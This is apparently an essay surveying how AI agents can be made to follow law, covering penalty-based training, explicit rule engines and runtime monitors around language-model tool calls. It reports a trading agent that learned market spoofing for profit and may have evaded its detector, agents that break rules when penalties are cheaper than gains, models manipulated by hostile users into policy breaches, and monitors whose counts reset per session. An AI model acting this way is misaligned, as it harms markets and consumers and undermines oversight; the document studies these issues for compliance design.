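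In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) asked whether a trading agent would discover spoofing without anyone intending it. He first programmed a spoofer and ran it in a simulated market with about a thousand other traders. He then used the results to train a neural network to score any sequence of 20 actions from 0 (innocent) to 1 (spoofing). On roughly 520,000 held-out sequences from the same simulator, the network missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms.

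He then replaced the spoofer with reinforcement learning agents that sought only profit. An agent that could not cancel orders made a mean of $405 a day, while one with the full set of actions made $61,764. The second agent had learned to spoof because it was profitable, and its mean spoofing score was 0.755. Such accidental spoofing might not be an offence under the regulator's guidance, which requires more than recklessness.

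To discourage spoofing, Byrd multiplied the reward for each profitable sale by one minus the spoofing score of the last 20 actions. The agent trained this way made $19,987 a day with a mean score of 0.072. For a separate agent, he left the rewards unchanged and used the detector to make suspicious actions less likely to be chosen. That agent made $21,871 a day with a score of 0.043, but this second method is partly a monitor, since the detector keeps affecting the agent's choices.

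The result shows that training can work against an offence that exists only in a pattern of actions, but the agent may still have been manipulating the market. The high-frequency traders that the spoofer had exploited still lost $86,130 on average against it, compared with $1,776 against the agent that could not cancel orders. The new strategy might be legitimate, or it might be manipulation that the detector had never seen, which would be norm avoidance. Byrd acknowledges that this guidance can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises.

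### When a penalty becomes a price

An agent that maximises profit minus penalties will break a rule whenever the expected profit from the breach exceeds the penalty. Suppose an eighth call has a one-in-ten chance of recovering the $266 that Eve was after. The expected gain is $26.60, so if the training penalty for a breach is equivalent to $20, the best policy is to call. *Law-Following AI* describes an agent like this, which obeys only when obedience is useful, as an "AI henchman".

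Byrd's multiplier deters highly profitable spoofing better than a fixed fine, because it takes a share of the profit however large the profit is. Spoofing can still be worthwhile, however. A score of 0.755 leaves the spoofer about a quarter of its reward, or roughly $15,000 a day on the average figures, which is far more than the $405 that the restricted agent earned. If the restricted agent's strategy had been the only alternative, spoofing would probably have remained the better choice. It did not, because the agent found another strategy that earned more after the reduction.

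The usual reply is to raise the penalty until it outweighs the reward from any breach. Neufeld relies on an earlier proof that, in a finite environment, a large enough weight on the penalties always makes the best policy one with the fewest expected breaches. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) gives an algorithm that computes the weights, including when some rules take priority over others. But the weights depend on the rewards in the training environment, so a collector that moved from $266 disputes to commercial loans would need to compute them again.

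Designers can also avoid setting an exchange rate between breaches and task performance by training the agent to put avoiding breaches strictly first. The agent estimates breaches and task performance separately. It finds the actions with the fewest expected breaches, then chooses among them by expected task performance. In the small Pac-Man game, this gave the same policy as the weighted sum. In the larger maze, the agent stayed on its starting square for the whole game because every move carried some risk of a breach, and a debt-collection agent trained this way might never make a call for the same reason.

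In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) reject strict priority. They argue that in risky environments, even a slight increase in the risk of breaking the most important rule makes the agent ignore everything else. They instead let a large improvement on a lesser rule outweigh a marginal loss on a greater one, and search for suitable penalties by trying many. This lets the agent act again, but it also brings back the exchange rate between rules. When every useful act carries some legal risk, I see no way for a trained agent to avoid choosing between inaction and such trade-offs. Human drivers and companies face the same choice.

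Some rules can correctly be treated as financial costs. Under the wash-sale rule, for example, a trading agent should weigh the lost tax deduction like any other cost. The designer has to decide which rules are of this kind, because the reward function represents taxes and prohibitions in the same way.

### Breaches with distant causes

A driver who shortens a weekly rest may break the law three weeks later by failing to make up the hours. To learn from a penalty for that violation, the agent has to connect it to a choice thousands of steps earlier. Discounting makes this harder. With the discount factor De Giacomo and colleagues used in their experiments, γ = 0.999, and steps of one minute, a penalty one week away would count for 0.999¹⁰⁰⁸⁰, or about 0.00004, of its size. A designer can move γ closer to 1, but this usually slows learning. Longer steps also help, but steps of an hour cannot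 capture a 45-minute break.

The enlarged state also makes learning harder, because a table-based learner needs a separate estimate for each of the 3,432 situations under the rolling call limit, combined with everything else it observes. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) makes the rules shorter by adding clocks to the automaton. These clocks work like the stopwatches in Müller and Joosten's automaton, except that they cannot pause, so they suit waiting periods and deadlines but not total driving time.

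The agent still has to distinguish the clock values as it learns. A clock that measures a seven-day wait in minutes has 10,082 possible values, and two such clocks have about 100 million combinations. In practice, the agent encounters few of these. In one simulated taxi task, the full state space had more than 23 million states, but the agent visited 2,990 of them and finished learning in 84 seconds.

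When the agent is rewarded matters as much as the number of states. Roy and colleagues gave a taxi three timed duties: pick up a passenger after at least 12 time units, reach a green zone within the next 15, and drop the passenger off within 15 more. The agent failed to learn the task reliably with a single reward at the end, but succeeded when it was rewarded for each duty completed on time. For a legal duty to make up missed rest, the equivalent would be a small reward for each hour made up, well before the deadline. This brings back the stalling problem, so the designer has to check that the agent can't collect these rewards without ever discharging the duty.

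Agents can also learn more from each attempt. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) uses a temporal logic whose rules can refer directly to numbers and data, such as a weight below 10 or an item's identification code. It combines two techniques to deal with rare rewards. One replays each experience as if the automaton had been in a different state, so the agent can learn from a drive well below the weekly limit what the same drive would have meant near it. The other treats whatever state a failed attempt reached as if it had been the goal. On the hardest of four simulated parking tasks, only agents trained with both techniques learned a successful policy.

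These results weaken the objection but don't remove it, because the tasks last for dozens or hundreds of steps, far fewer than a month of driving in one-minute steps.

### Changed rules

A policy trained under one version of a rule may be wrong under the next. If a legislature lowered the weekly driving cap from 56 hours to 54, someone would have to change the automaton, and the estimates learned with the old automaton would no longer apply.

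The 2025 bolt from Neufeld and colleagues offers a partial solution. It keeps a separate set of estimates for each rule, and the agent adds them up with the weights when it chooses an action. Setting a rule's weight to zero switches the rule off and restoring the weight switches it back on, which works well for a temporary suspension. A new rule, or a new number in an existing rule, still requires training, but only for the affected part if the rest stays valid.

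Even retraining can fail if the new rule depends on a distinction that the agent does not perceive. In the larger Pac-Man maze, Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The retrained agent continued to avoid both, because its inputs counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour. After she split that input by colour, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and 0.020 orange ones. Such changes are common in law. If a regulator exempted calls that a consumer had requested, an agent whose inputs did not mark those calls could not use the exemption.

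Language models have an advantage here because a developer can replace the text of a rule without retraining the model. Developers already shape these models' behavior through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's judgments of a model's outputs. In principle, the reward could instead come from an automaton that scores a whole sequence of tool calls, such as a week of calls to one consumer. None of the experiments above tried this. They used game players, simulated robots and vehicles, and a trading program, so they are better evidence for the method than for any claim about language-model agents. Even a model that has learned to respect a quota can miscount its calls.

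### What training can guarantee

De Giacomo and colleagues say they do not guarantee compliance during or after training. One reason is that a bolt's requirements can be impossible to meet. Another is that the theorems in this field describe optimal policies, and the proofs that learning reaches them typically require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, which no real training run does. The penalised Pac-Man agent still ate a ghost about once every seven games.

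Even an optimal policy may not do what a lawyer would want. Neufeld and colleagues prove that, if the rules never conflict, a policy that is optimal for every rule minimises the *discounted* number of violations. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, two violations 700 steps from now count for slightly less than one violation now. If each step is a minute, the policy would commit two violations in about 12 hours to avoid one now.

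A defender of training can reply that no method guarantees compliance when some events are outside the agent's control, and that testing can show whether the risk is acceptable. Testing does help, but an agent that completes 1,000 independent test weeks without a breach could still have a true breach rate as high as 0.3% per week at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At that rate, a collector pursuing 100,000 debts would commit about 300 breaches a week. The estimate holds only if the test weeks resemble the real ones.

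A stronger check is to verify the finished policy with model checking. De Giacomo and colleagues explain that this requires someone to model how the agent's actions affect the facts that the rules mention. With their method, the designer doesn't need to do this for training, because the simulator connects the actions to those facts.

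## The case for an explicit rule engine

Supporters of rule engines want the law written as text that both people and programs can read. Once a rule is written, the engine applies it the same way every time and cites it to explain each result. When the legislature amends the law, someone edits the text of the rule. By contrast, a company can test how often a trained agent breaks a rule, but it cannot read the rule in the agent's policy and correct a number there.

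Genesereth (2021), in *The Legacy of Hammurabi*, describes this approach as part of *computational law*, the field that automates legal reasoning. He thinks the field's most immediate use is *compliance management*, meaning software that assesses whether people comply with rules, helps them comply or enforces the rules. One example is TurboTax, which millions of Americans use to prepare their tax returns. Another is Portico, a prototype from Symbium that helps architects and homeowners design buildings that comply with planning and building codes.

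An ordinary program could do the same calculations, but Genesereth objects that developers would need one program to check compliance, another to plan for it and more code to explain the results. In *logic programming*, the programmer states only the rules, and a general interpreter draws conclusions from them. Suppose a company forbids managers to share an office with their subordinates, but John manages Ken and they share room 22. The interpreter can use the same rule to detect the breach, suggest room assignments that avoid it and show the steps behind its answer. For the debt collector, the interpreter would need only one rule to refuse the eighth call on 7 April, give 8 April as the next lawful date and list the seven calls that count toward the limit.

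Genesereth compares such a system to a friendly police officer in the back seat, who tells the driver about a rule before the driver breaks it. An autonomous agent could consult a rule engine in the same way before each action.

### From trigger to breach

The *event calculus*, a logic that Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986, is a common way to track an obligation over time. It uses a record of events to derive *fluents*, which are facts that can start and stop being true. A fluent holds if an earlier event started it and no event has ended it since, so nobody has to re-enter it each day.

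The collector's duty to send a written notice within five days of first contacting a consumer about a debt *D* needs four rules:

- FirstContact(*D*) on day *t* starts the fluent Owes(*D*, *t* + 5).
- SendNotice(*D*) ends that fluent.
- Pay(*D*) also ends it.
- If Owes(*D*, *d*) still holds after day *d*, the collector has breached section 809.

Suppose the first contact is on 3 August, so the deadline is 8 August. A notice on 6 August fulfils the duty. If the collector sends nothing and the consumer does not pay, the engine reports a breach on 9 August. The fluent continues to hold after that, so the collector still owes the notice. A designer who wanted the duty to lapse at the deadline would have to add a rule.

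If the consumer pays on 5 August, the duty ends even though the collector has done nothing. *The Life and Times of Identified, Situated, and Conflicting Norms* (2002) calls this nullification, and lists it with fulfilment and violation as the ways a duty can end. The paper also attaches a time to each conclusion, so that the engine can reach a different one later without contradicting itself. If the collector learns on Thursday that Monday's call went to a stranger's number, the engine can correctly leave the call out on Thursday even though it was also correct to count it on Monday.

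*Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (Akinkunmi and Babalola, 2018) points out an error in a simpler design that stores an obligation as just an act and a deadline. The engine treats the obligation as fulfilled if the record contains the act at any time before the deadline, even if the agent did it before the duty arose. Suppose the collector sent the same consumer a notice about another debt in March, and the program recorded it only as "notice sent to this consumer". When the new duty arises in August, the engine finds the March notice and immediately reports the duty as fulfilled.

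Deleting each act once it has fulfilled a duty would prevent the error but would also remove acts that look-back rules need. Akinkunmi and Babalola instead make the required timing part of the norm. In their example, a robot must start sweeping within four time units after the snow stops. If it snows from time 10 to time 20, a sweep that starts at 12 does not count, but one that starts at 23 does. But if the collector first contacts a consumer about two debts in the same week, one letter could meet both time limits, so the record of the letter must also identify the debt.

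Their system also gives each rule an identifier and dates of enactment and repeal, so the engine can identify the broken rule and check that it was in force. However, their clause for detecting a broken obligation checks only that the record contains no timely act, and it also needs to check that the deadline has passed. Logic programs usually treat anything missing from the record as not having happened, so an engine that ran this clause as written would report a breach as soon as the duty arose.

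An agent may also need to determine which obligations it would have after acts it is still considering. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) adds obligations to the situation calculus, a related logic in which an agent can work this out by reasoning backwards from the planned acts to the starting situation. The paper leaves breaches to future work.

### Exceptions and fallback duties

In ordinary logic, a new fact can never cancel a conclusion, so a general rule has to list all its exceptions. *Defeasible deontic logic* avoids this by letting a stronger rule defeat a weaker one. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, use it to control a robot. If we treat the seven-call presumption as a ban, the debt collector's rules could be:

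- *r*₁: if the window contains seven counted calls, the collector must not call.
- *r*₂: if the consumer has agreed to the call, the collector may call.
- *r*₂ takes priority over *r*₁.

With seven calls in the window and no consent, *r*₁ forbids the next call. Adding consent to the facts makes the call lawful, and the ban returns if the consumer revokes consent. If a regulator later created another exception, an engineer could add a rule and a priority without rewriting *r*₁.

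The logic can also put duties in order, so that a second one applies if the agent breaks the first. An engine can therefore determine what a driver must do after missing a required rest.

### Checking a law and planning under it

When a law is machine-readable, people can also test the law itself. In Müller and Joosten's stopwatch automaton for the European driving rules, lowering the weekly cap means changing one number. A legislature could check whether drivers can still comply before adopting the change.

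Müller and Joosten call a law *consistent* if at least one possible record complies with it. Their algorithm searches for such a record and can also check whether a particular kind of behaviour is ever lawful. For example, the break rule in Article 7 says that a split break must "comply with the provisions of the first paragraph", but that paragraph requires an uninterrupted break, so read literally, the rule is impossible to satisfy with a split break. Müller and Joosten noticed the problem themselves and chose a workable reading. A consistency check on a literal encoding would have shown that no record could lawfully use the split break.

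A driver who wants to plan ahead faces what they call the *scheduling problem*. Given the law, the record so far, an activity such as driving, and a number of minutes *n*, the task is to find an *n*-minute continuation that keeps the whole record lawful and contains as much of that activity as possible, or to report that no lawful continuation exists. They give an algorithm for this problem.

1. For each minute, list every combination of automaton state and stopwatch values.
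2. Link each combination to the ones that can follow it. For past minutes, keep only links that match the recorded activity, and for future minutes allow any activity.
3. Working forwards, store the largest number of driving minutes with which the driver could reach each combination.
4. At the end, choose the lawful combination with the largest number and trace its path back.

Suppose a driver has driven for four hours without a break and has two hours left to plan. Under the break rule alone, the driver can drive for at most 75 of those 120 minutes, because the other 45 must go to a break. The break can start at once or after up to 30 more minutes of driving. The algorithm treats these schedules as equally good, although a driver with a delivery due in half an hour would prefer to drive first.

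These abilities can require a lot of computation. The worst-case bound for scheduling contains the same factor of about 6 × 10⁴⁰ as the bound for checking a record, and the bound for the consistency check contains the cube of that factor, about 2 × 10¹²². Müller and Joosten do not report running either algorithm on the full regulation.

### Legal reasoning inside a planner

A planner can treat a rule as a hard limit or attach a penalty to breaking it. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) uses penalties. Each norm specifies a triggering act, the act it requires or forbids, a deadline and a penalty. In the paper's example, an agent plans earthquake relief. Organising a survivors' camp is worth 18 points, and building a shelter within three time units of detecting shocks is a breach with a 5-point penalty, so a plan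 that completed the camp through this breach would still gain 13. The planner chooses the plan with the highest total. It can therefore act when rules conflict, but it will also break a rule when doing so gives a higher total, as can an agent trained with penalties.

Waldner and colleagues compared both approaches on a simulated robot arm that pushed a cube across a 3-by-3 grid to the cell opposite its start. The centre cell was off limits at first. Early in each run, a sign turned yellow, which required the robot to take the cube to a checkpoint. If the cube had stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turned green and the centre opened. Otherwise the sign turned red and the robot had to stop. The law depended on only one yes-or-no fact about the robot's earlier acts, whether the cube had entered the centre, and the simulator recorded it.

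Before each push, the planner considered sequences of up to three pushes. A learned model predicted from camera images where the cube would end up, and the rule engine determined what the law required there. Three versions of the planner made 400 runs each.

| Planner | Reached the goal | Kept the centre-cell rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the law | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Adds a cost for each breach | 95.8% | 44.8% |
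| Discards plans with a predicted breach | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The third planner still broke the rule in about a third of its runs, mainly because the predictions were wrong. It also reached the goal less often, because a breach could turn the sign red and stop the robot. The exception for a green sign did affect its behaviour, as it moved the cube into the centre in 53.5% of the decisions where the sign allowed it and in 7.4% of those where it could have done so unlawfully. The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning each push took 12.5 seconds.

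Waldner and colleagues also added a rule during the runs requiring the cube to return to its starting cell, and withdrew any green sign at the same time. The cube was in the centre when this happened in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 112 of these the robot had held a valid permission until then. A fallback duty to leave the centre got the cube out by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. The engine could apply the new rule without retraining, but the sudden change put robots that had obeyed the law in breach of it.

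A second implementation from 2026 uses the rules of a contract directly as program code. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, programmed a contract for an imaginary robot guard dog, Fluffy. The dog must stop anyone who comes within 100 metres of the home at night, must stay within 200 metres of the home and may use its taser. Each rule pairs conditions with conclusions, which matches how Wolfram Language replaces one expression with another. Wiles separates obligations and permissions from definitions. For example, a definition makes someone who has signed a contract an employee, and a permission lets employees into the office.

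Naively chaining such rules can produce false duties. From "you should exercise daily" and "if you exercise daily, you should eat plenty", a simple engine derives a duty to eat plenty that applies even if you never exercise. Wiles's version derives only a combined duty to exercise and eat plenty.

The dog's rules gave the right result in all five test scenarios. When a person was 80 metres away at night, the rules required the dog to stop the person and allowed it to use the taser. When the dog was 250 metres from home, the result was a violation. Wiles argues that such a contract lets people govern a machine whose reasoning they cannot inspect, because they can read which rules applied and on what facts. But none of the dog's rules depends on earlier events, the engine cannot prioritise conflicting duties, and nothing makes the dog act on the results. The demonstration therefore supports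 the claim that executable rules are readable, but provides little evidence about whether they can govern an agent over time.

### What the engine needs

A rule engine can only be as accurate as its facts. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue that software that checks whether AI systems comply with regulation needs inputs that are comprehensive, current and attestable, meaning that someone can verify information from untrusted sources. The debt collector's record must meet the same requirements. If the record lacks one call, the engine may permit an eighth. If the record lacks a notice the collector sent, the engine reports a breach that never happened. Marino and Lane consider wrongly finding compliance the more serious error, because nobody then corrects the problem.

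Wiles attributes the success of tax software partly to the facts it uses, which are mostly numbers that people can trace to source documents. People still cheat, but mostly when they classify real events into accounting categories, before the calculation starts. A rule engine for debt collection calls would have a similar weak point in the entry that records whether a call reached the consumer.

An engine can judge a finished record without a model of how the world will respond, but planning requires one. The scheduling algorithm assumes that a driver can start any activity at any minute, so its best schedule may call for a break where there is nowhere to park. In the robot experiment, a planner that received the cube's true position complied in 93% of runs, compared with 64.7% for the one that relied on predictions. Prediction errors also created false duties: 68 of the 129 orders to leave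 the centre applied to a cube that was not there. Adding a four-centimetre safety margin raised compliance from 64.7% to 88.7% and also improved the success rate. An engineer has to choose this margin, whereas a trained driver learns to leave a similar one.

Someone also has to write the engine's rules. Language models reduce this work, although code can run without errors and still encode the wrong rule. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) uses a language model to turn regulations into executable code. It scored between 3.1 and 12.3 points above competing systems on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

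Some legal concepts remain difficult to compute even when the code is easy to write. Genesereth's example is a ban on vehicles in a park, which leaves open whether a skateboard is a vehicle and whether a helicopter hovering ten feet above the grass is in the park. Even the robot's simple ban on the centre cell needed interpretation. When Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs of the strict planner under different readings of the ban, compliance ranged from 65.5% to 97.8%. The readings differed in whether they considered the whole cube or only its midpoint, and its whole path or only where it came to rest.

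Genesereth replies that automating a law can be useful even if the automation is imperfect. Newtonian mechanics is wrong in some cases, but people rely on it nearly all the time and use other methods for the rest. In law, courts can handle the exceptions. The comparison is reasonable for rules made of dates and counts, but it depends on someone recognising the exceptional cases, and an agent with a target to meet may create more of them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who say that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code and that provisions requiring judgement need a human decision-maker. It proposes keeping each provision's ordinary wording and legal interpretation alongside any coded version. For the collector with three debts to pursue, the engine could then count the calls and leave a person to decide whether 21 in a week amount to harassment.

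## The case for a monitor around a learned agent

A debt collector's voice agent has to decide when to call, what repayment to offer and how to respond to an angry consumer. Training can teach it to make these decisions well, but cannot guarantee that it will never exceed the seven-call limit. Since a rule engine can count calls reliably but cannot hold the conversation, a hybrid monitor combines the two approaches. The learned agent chooses how to reach the goal, while a small separate program keeps the trace, applies the rule and decides whether each proposed action goes ahead.

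This program has an easier task than a planner with a rule engine inside it. Waldner and colleagues' strictest planner often broke its rule because it mispredicted where a cube would end up. A monitor that enforces a limit on calls doesn't need such predictions, because it only compares the proposed call with a record of past calls. People can also check a small program more thoroughly than a neural network. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a security monitor built in Lean, a language with a proof checker, so that developers can prove that a policy never allows, for example, network access after the agent has read a sensitive file.

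A monitor seems to harm performance least when the agent inside it already tends to comply. Neufeld's filter ruined the play of a Pac-Man agent trained without penalties, but an agent trained with penalties played well under it.

### One tool call through a monitor

Language-model agents act on the world through *tool calls*. The model writes the name of a function and its arguments, such as a refund and its amount, and ordinary software then runs the function. A monitor can check each call before the software runs it.

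*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) explains its system, ContrAgent, using the example of a shop that requires approval before any refund and caps refunds at $42. Suppose the agent has obtained approval and proposes a $50 refund.

1. **Event.** The monitor intercepts the proposed call and adds it to the trace as a candidate entry.
2. **Labels.** It runs a fixed set of yes-or-no tests on the entry. "This is a refund" is true, and "the amount is at most $42" is false.
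3. **Counters.** It updates any running totals, such as the number of refunds so far, and compares them with their limits. Each comparison gives another yes-or-no label.
4. **Automaton state.** The automaton reads the labels and moves. Its state already records the approval, so the refund is not too early, but the excessive amount leads to a state from which no continuation is lawful.
5. **Verdict.** The monitor reports a permanent violation.
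6. **Response.** It blocks the call before the refund function runs, removes the candidate from the trace and sends the agent a message that identifies the broken rule. The agent can then propose $40.

A contract can also require the monitor to substitute a safe action or pass the case to a person. If the agent had skipped the approval, the message could have included an instruction to get approval first. Removing the blocked call from the trace matters for quotas, because a collector's blocked calls would otherwise count toward its limit even though they were never placed.

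### Agent-C: checking the call as the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which uses a logic solver instead of an automaton. Developers write rules with operators such as "before", "after" and "for all". One retail rule lets the agent open an order only if it has already successfully looked up the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer. The trace may not show who owns an order, so the shop's developers supply a function that reads this from the database.

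For each proposed call, Agent-C translates the rules and the trace, including the new call, into formulas of first-order logic. The Z3 solver then determines whether any continuation of the trace would satisfy all the rules. If none would, Agent-C rejects the call. For example, if the agent must close every file it opens, Agent-C lets it open a file because it can still close the file later. When the agent tries to stop, the solver checks whether ending the trace there would satisfy all the rules.

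Kamath and colleagues prove that a session that ends normally complies with all the specified rules. If a session ends with an error, the agent may have left a duty unperformed. Agent-C can prevent a forbidden call, but it cannot make the model carry out a required one.

How Agent-C recovers from a rejected call depends on how much access the developer has to the model. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can discard the call and let the model continue from just before it, with a penalty against writing the same thing again. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again from the start. On the small open model Qwen3-8B, continuing from before the rejected call completed 42.1% of retail tasks, compared with 36.5% for prompting again, and produced at least 40% fewer output tokens.

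The main tests used τ-bench, in which a language model plays customers who want to return goods or change flights, and a written policy limits what the agent may do for them. Kamath and colleagues ran its 115 retail and 50 airline tasks and added 34 in which the user tries to make the agent break the policy. Across all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised the share in which the agent followed the policy from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, both from 2025. Without Agent-C, the models followed the policy more often with ordinary customers than they did across all the tasks, at least in retail.

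| Model and tasks | Kept the policy, alone | Kept the policy, with Agent-C | Completed the task within the policy, alone | Completed the task within the policy, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

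The hostile users did far more damage. Without Agent-C, Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in only 4 of 17 such retail tasks and carried out the harmful request in 5. In another test, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account. Sonnet 4.5 on its own tried to make the refund, even though its instructions prohibited it. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person.

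The 100% figures are to be expected, because Agent-C cannot issue a call that its solver has rejected. The completion figures are a better test, and they show that the monitor did not make the agents less useful. They count only tasks that the agent completed without a breach, so they rise whenever a lawful success replaces an unlawful one. On the airline tasks, Agent-C made another 30% of Sonnet 4.5's runs lawful but raised completions by only 1.5 percentage points, so stopping a breach seldom led the agent to finish the task lawfully.

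Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with two other guardrails, though only on the open Qwen3 models. AgentSpec checks calls against rules, each made up of a trigger, a condition and a response. DynaGuard is a second language model that judges each call against the written policy. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B with ordinary customers.

| Guardrail | Retail: kept the policy | Retail: completed | Airline: kept the policy | Airline: completed |
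|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

Agent-C more than doubled the number of retail tasks the model completed, while DynaGuard cut it by more than half. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec completed slightly more than Agent-C but allowed a breach in about a fifth of the runs. The extra checking raised the average task time from 333 seconds with no guardrail to 480 seconds with Agent-C.

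### ContrAgent: contracts, counters and three verdicts

ContrAgent processes the logic of its rules before the agent starts. Each rule is a *contract* that pairs an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee about the agent's own behaviour. For example, if the shop's policy service supplies valid authorisations, the agent must issue refunds only within the authorised limit. The assumption and the guarantee are both formulas in linear temporal logic for finite traces, and each corresponds to an automaton.

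The monitor keeps numbers outside the automaton, which receives only whether a comparison such as "at most two transfers so far" is true. This avoids the huge number of states that finite automata need for the European driving rules. The time per check also does not grow with the length of the trace.

After every event, each contract has one of three verdicts:

- FAIL means that the agent has broken its guarantee and no continuation can repair this.
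- IDLE means that the assumption has permanently failed, so the contract no longer binds the agent.
- ACTIVE means that neither has happened. A duty may still be outstanding.

Suppose the agent must send a confirmation after each refund. After a refund, the contract stays ACTIVE because the agent can still send the confirmation. When the session is about to end, ContrAgent reminds the agent to send it. If the agent finishes without doing so, the verdict becomes FAIL.

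Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking, healthcare and university administration. Each task comes with a procedure that either permits or forbids what the customer wants. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and ran 40 tasks in each field.

| Method | Completed permitted tasks | Blocked forbidden tasks | Added time per task |
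|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

An agent that reads the rules in its prompt becomes too cautious as the number of rules grows. It completed 87% of permitted tasks with one or two constraints, but only 18% with ten or more. ContrAgent completed at least 77% in every group. Its largest drop in any field was in healthcare, where completions fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after being told that a call was blocked, although it could have.

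Xiao and colleagues then replaced the agent with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With the procedure in the prompt, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell from 94% to 45%. With ContrAgent, it stayed at 98%, while completions fell from 90% to 68%. This is good evidence for dividing the work between the agent and a monitor, because using a weaker model did not reduce compliance. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, which develops the software from which ContrAgent derives, so an independent replication would be useful.

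The check is very fast. On SOPBench, with 38 to 65 contracts in force, the median delay before a call was about 0.1 milliseconds. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the median was about 0.6 milliseconds with 43 contracts, and 99% of checks took less than 1.4 milliseconds.

In the τ²-bench test, ContrAgent scored 4,464 recorded runs by four older models against 37 rules from the written policies, without blocking any actions. The benchmark's own score measures only whether the shop's database ends up in the right state. By that measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in all four attempts at 59.6% of the retail tasks, but the figure fell to zero when every attempt also had to follow the rules.

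Almost all of that drop comes from a minor rule. The policies forbid the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, and Claude 3.7 did so in at least 97% of its successful runs. Without this rule, its retail score is 59%. Other breaches were more serious. In the telecom tasks, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of its successful runs. A monitor can therefore find breaches that outcome tests miss, but the number of breaches is a poor measure of the harm they did.

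### Writing the debt-call rule

Neither system can express the whole debt-call rule in its own language. In Agent-C, a developer could write:

`Forall(place_call(person=p, debt=d), state(counted_calls(p, d)) <= 6 && state(days_since_talk(p, d)) >= 7)`

This allows a call only if at most six counted calls to that person about that debt were made today or in the previous six days, and the last conversation was at least seven days ago. Agent-C's language has no clock, no look-back window and no way to count, so the functions `counted_calls` and `days_since_talk` have to read the call log, leave out busy lines and wrong numbers, apply the consumer's consents and compare dates. The solver only compares their results with six and seven, and Kamath and colleagues' proof does not cover whether those results are right.

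ContrAgent comes closer to handling the waiting period. It can test how much time has passed since an event, so a contract could require at least seven days between the last conversation and the agent's next call. This test is an addition to the software and is not part of the formal model. The contract would also be slightly too strict. After a conversation at 17:00 on Friday 14 August, Regulation F permits a call at 09:00 on Friday 21 August, only six days and 16 hours later.

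The seven-call limit fits less well because ContrAgent counts calls to a tool over the whole session and for all debts together. After the seventh call, it would refuse every further one until a new session began, then allow seven more, even on the same day. It lacks a counter that covers the last seven days for each pair of person and debt, and a record that outlasts the session. Adding these would not change the automaton, which would still read one yes-or-no label. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, a rate over a rolling window needs either a special encoding or a richer language.

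Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released such a language, called Dogwood, in 2026 and uses it in a commercial service that checks agents' tool calls. One example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* forbids a fourth transfer of funds within any five minutes. Replacing "transfer" with "call", adding a test for the same person and debt, and changing the numbers would make this almost exactly the seven-call limit.

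But according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the service accepts windows of at most 24 hours. It also keeps a separate history for each session. The calling software chooses the session identifier, so it can reset the count by starting a new session. When a developer adds or changes a rule about past events, the service ends all open sessions, and their replacements start with an empty history. If a regulator lowered the limit from seven calls to five, last week's calls would still count legally, but the monitor would no longer have a record of them.

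The developer also has to decide when to count a call. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a $5,000 cap and three transfers of $2,000 that arrive at once. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished yet, while a policy that adds up requests refuses the third. A collector that dials several numbers at once would likewise have to count each call as it places it. But a call to a busy line does not count under Regulation F, and the collector learns that the line is busy only after dialing. The monitor would have to add the call immediately and remove it if the line was busy.

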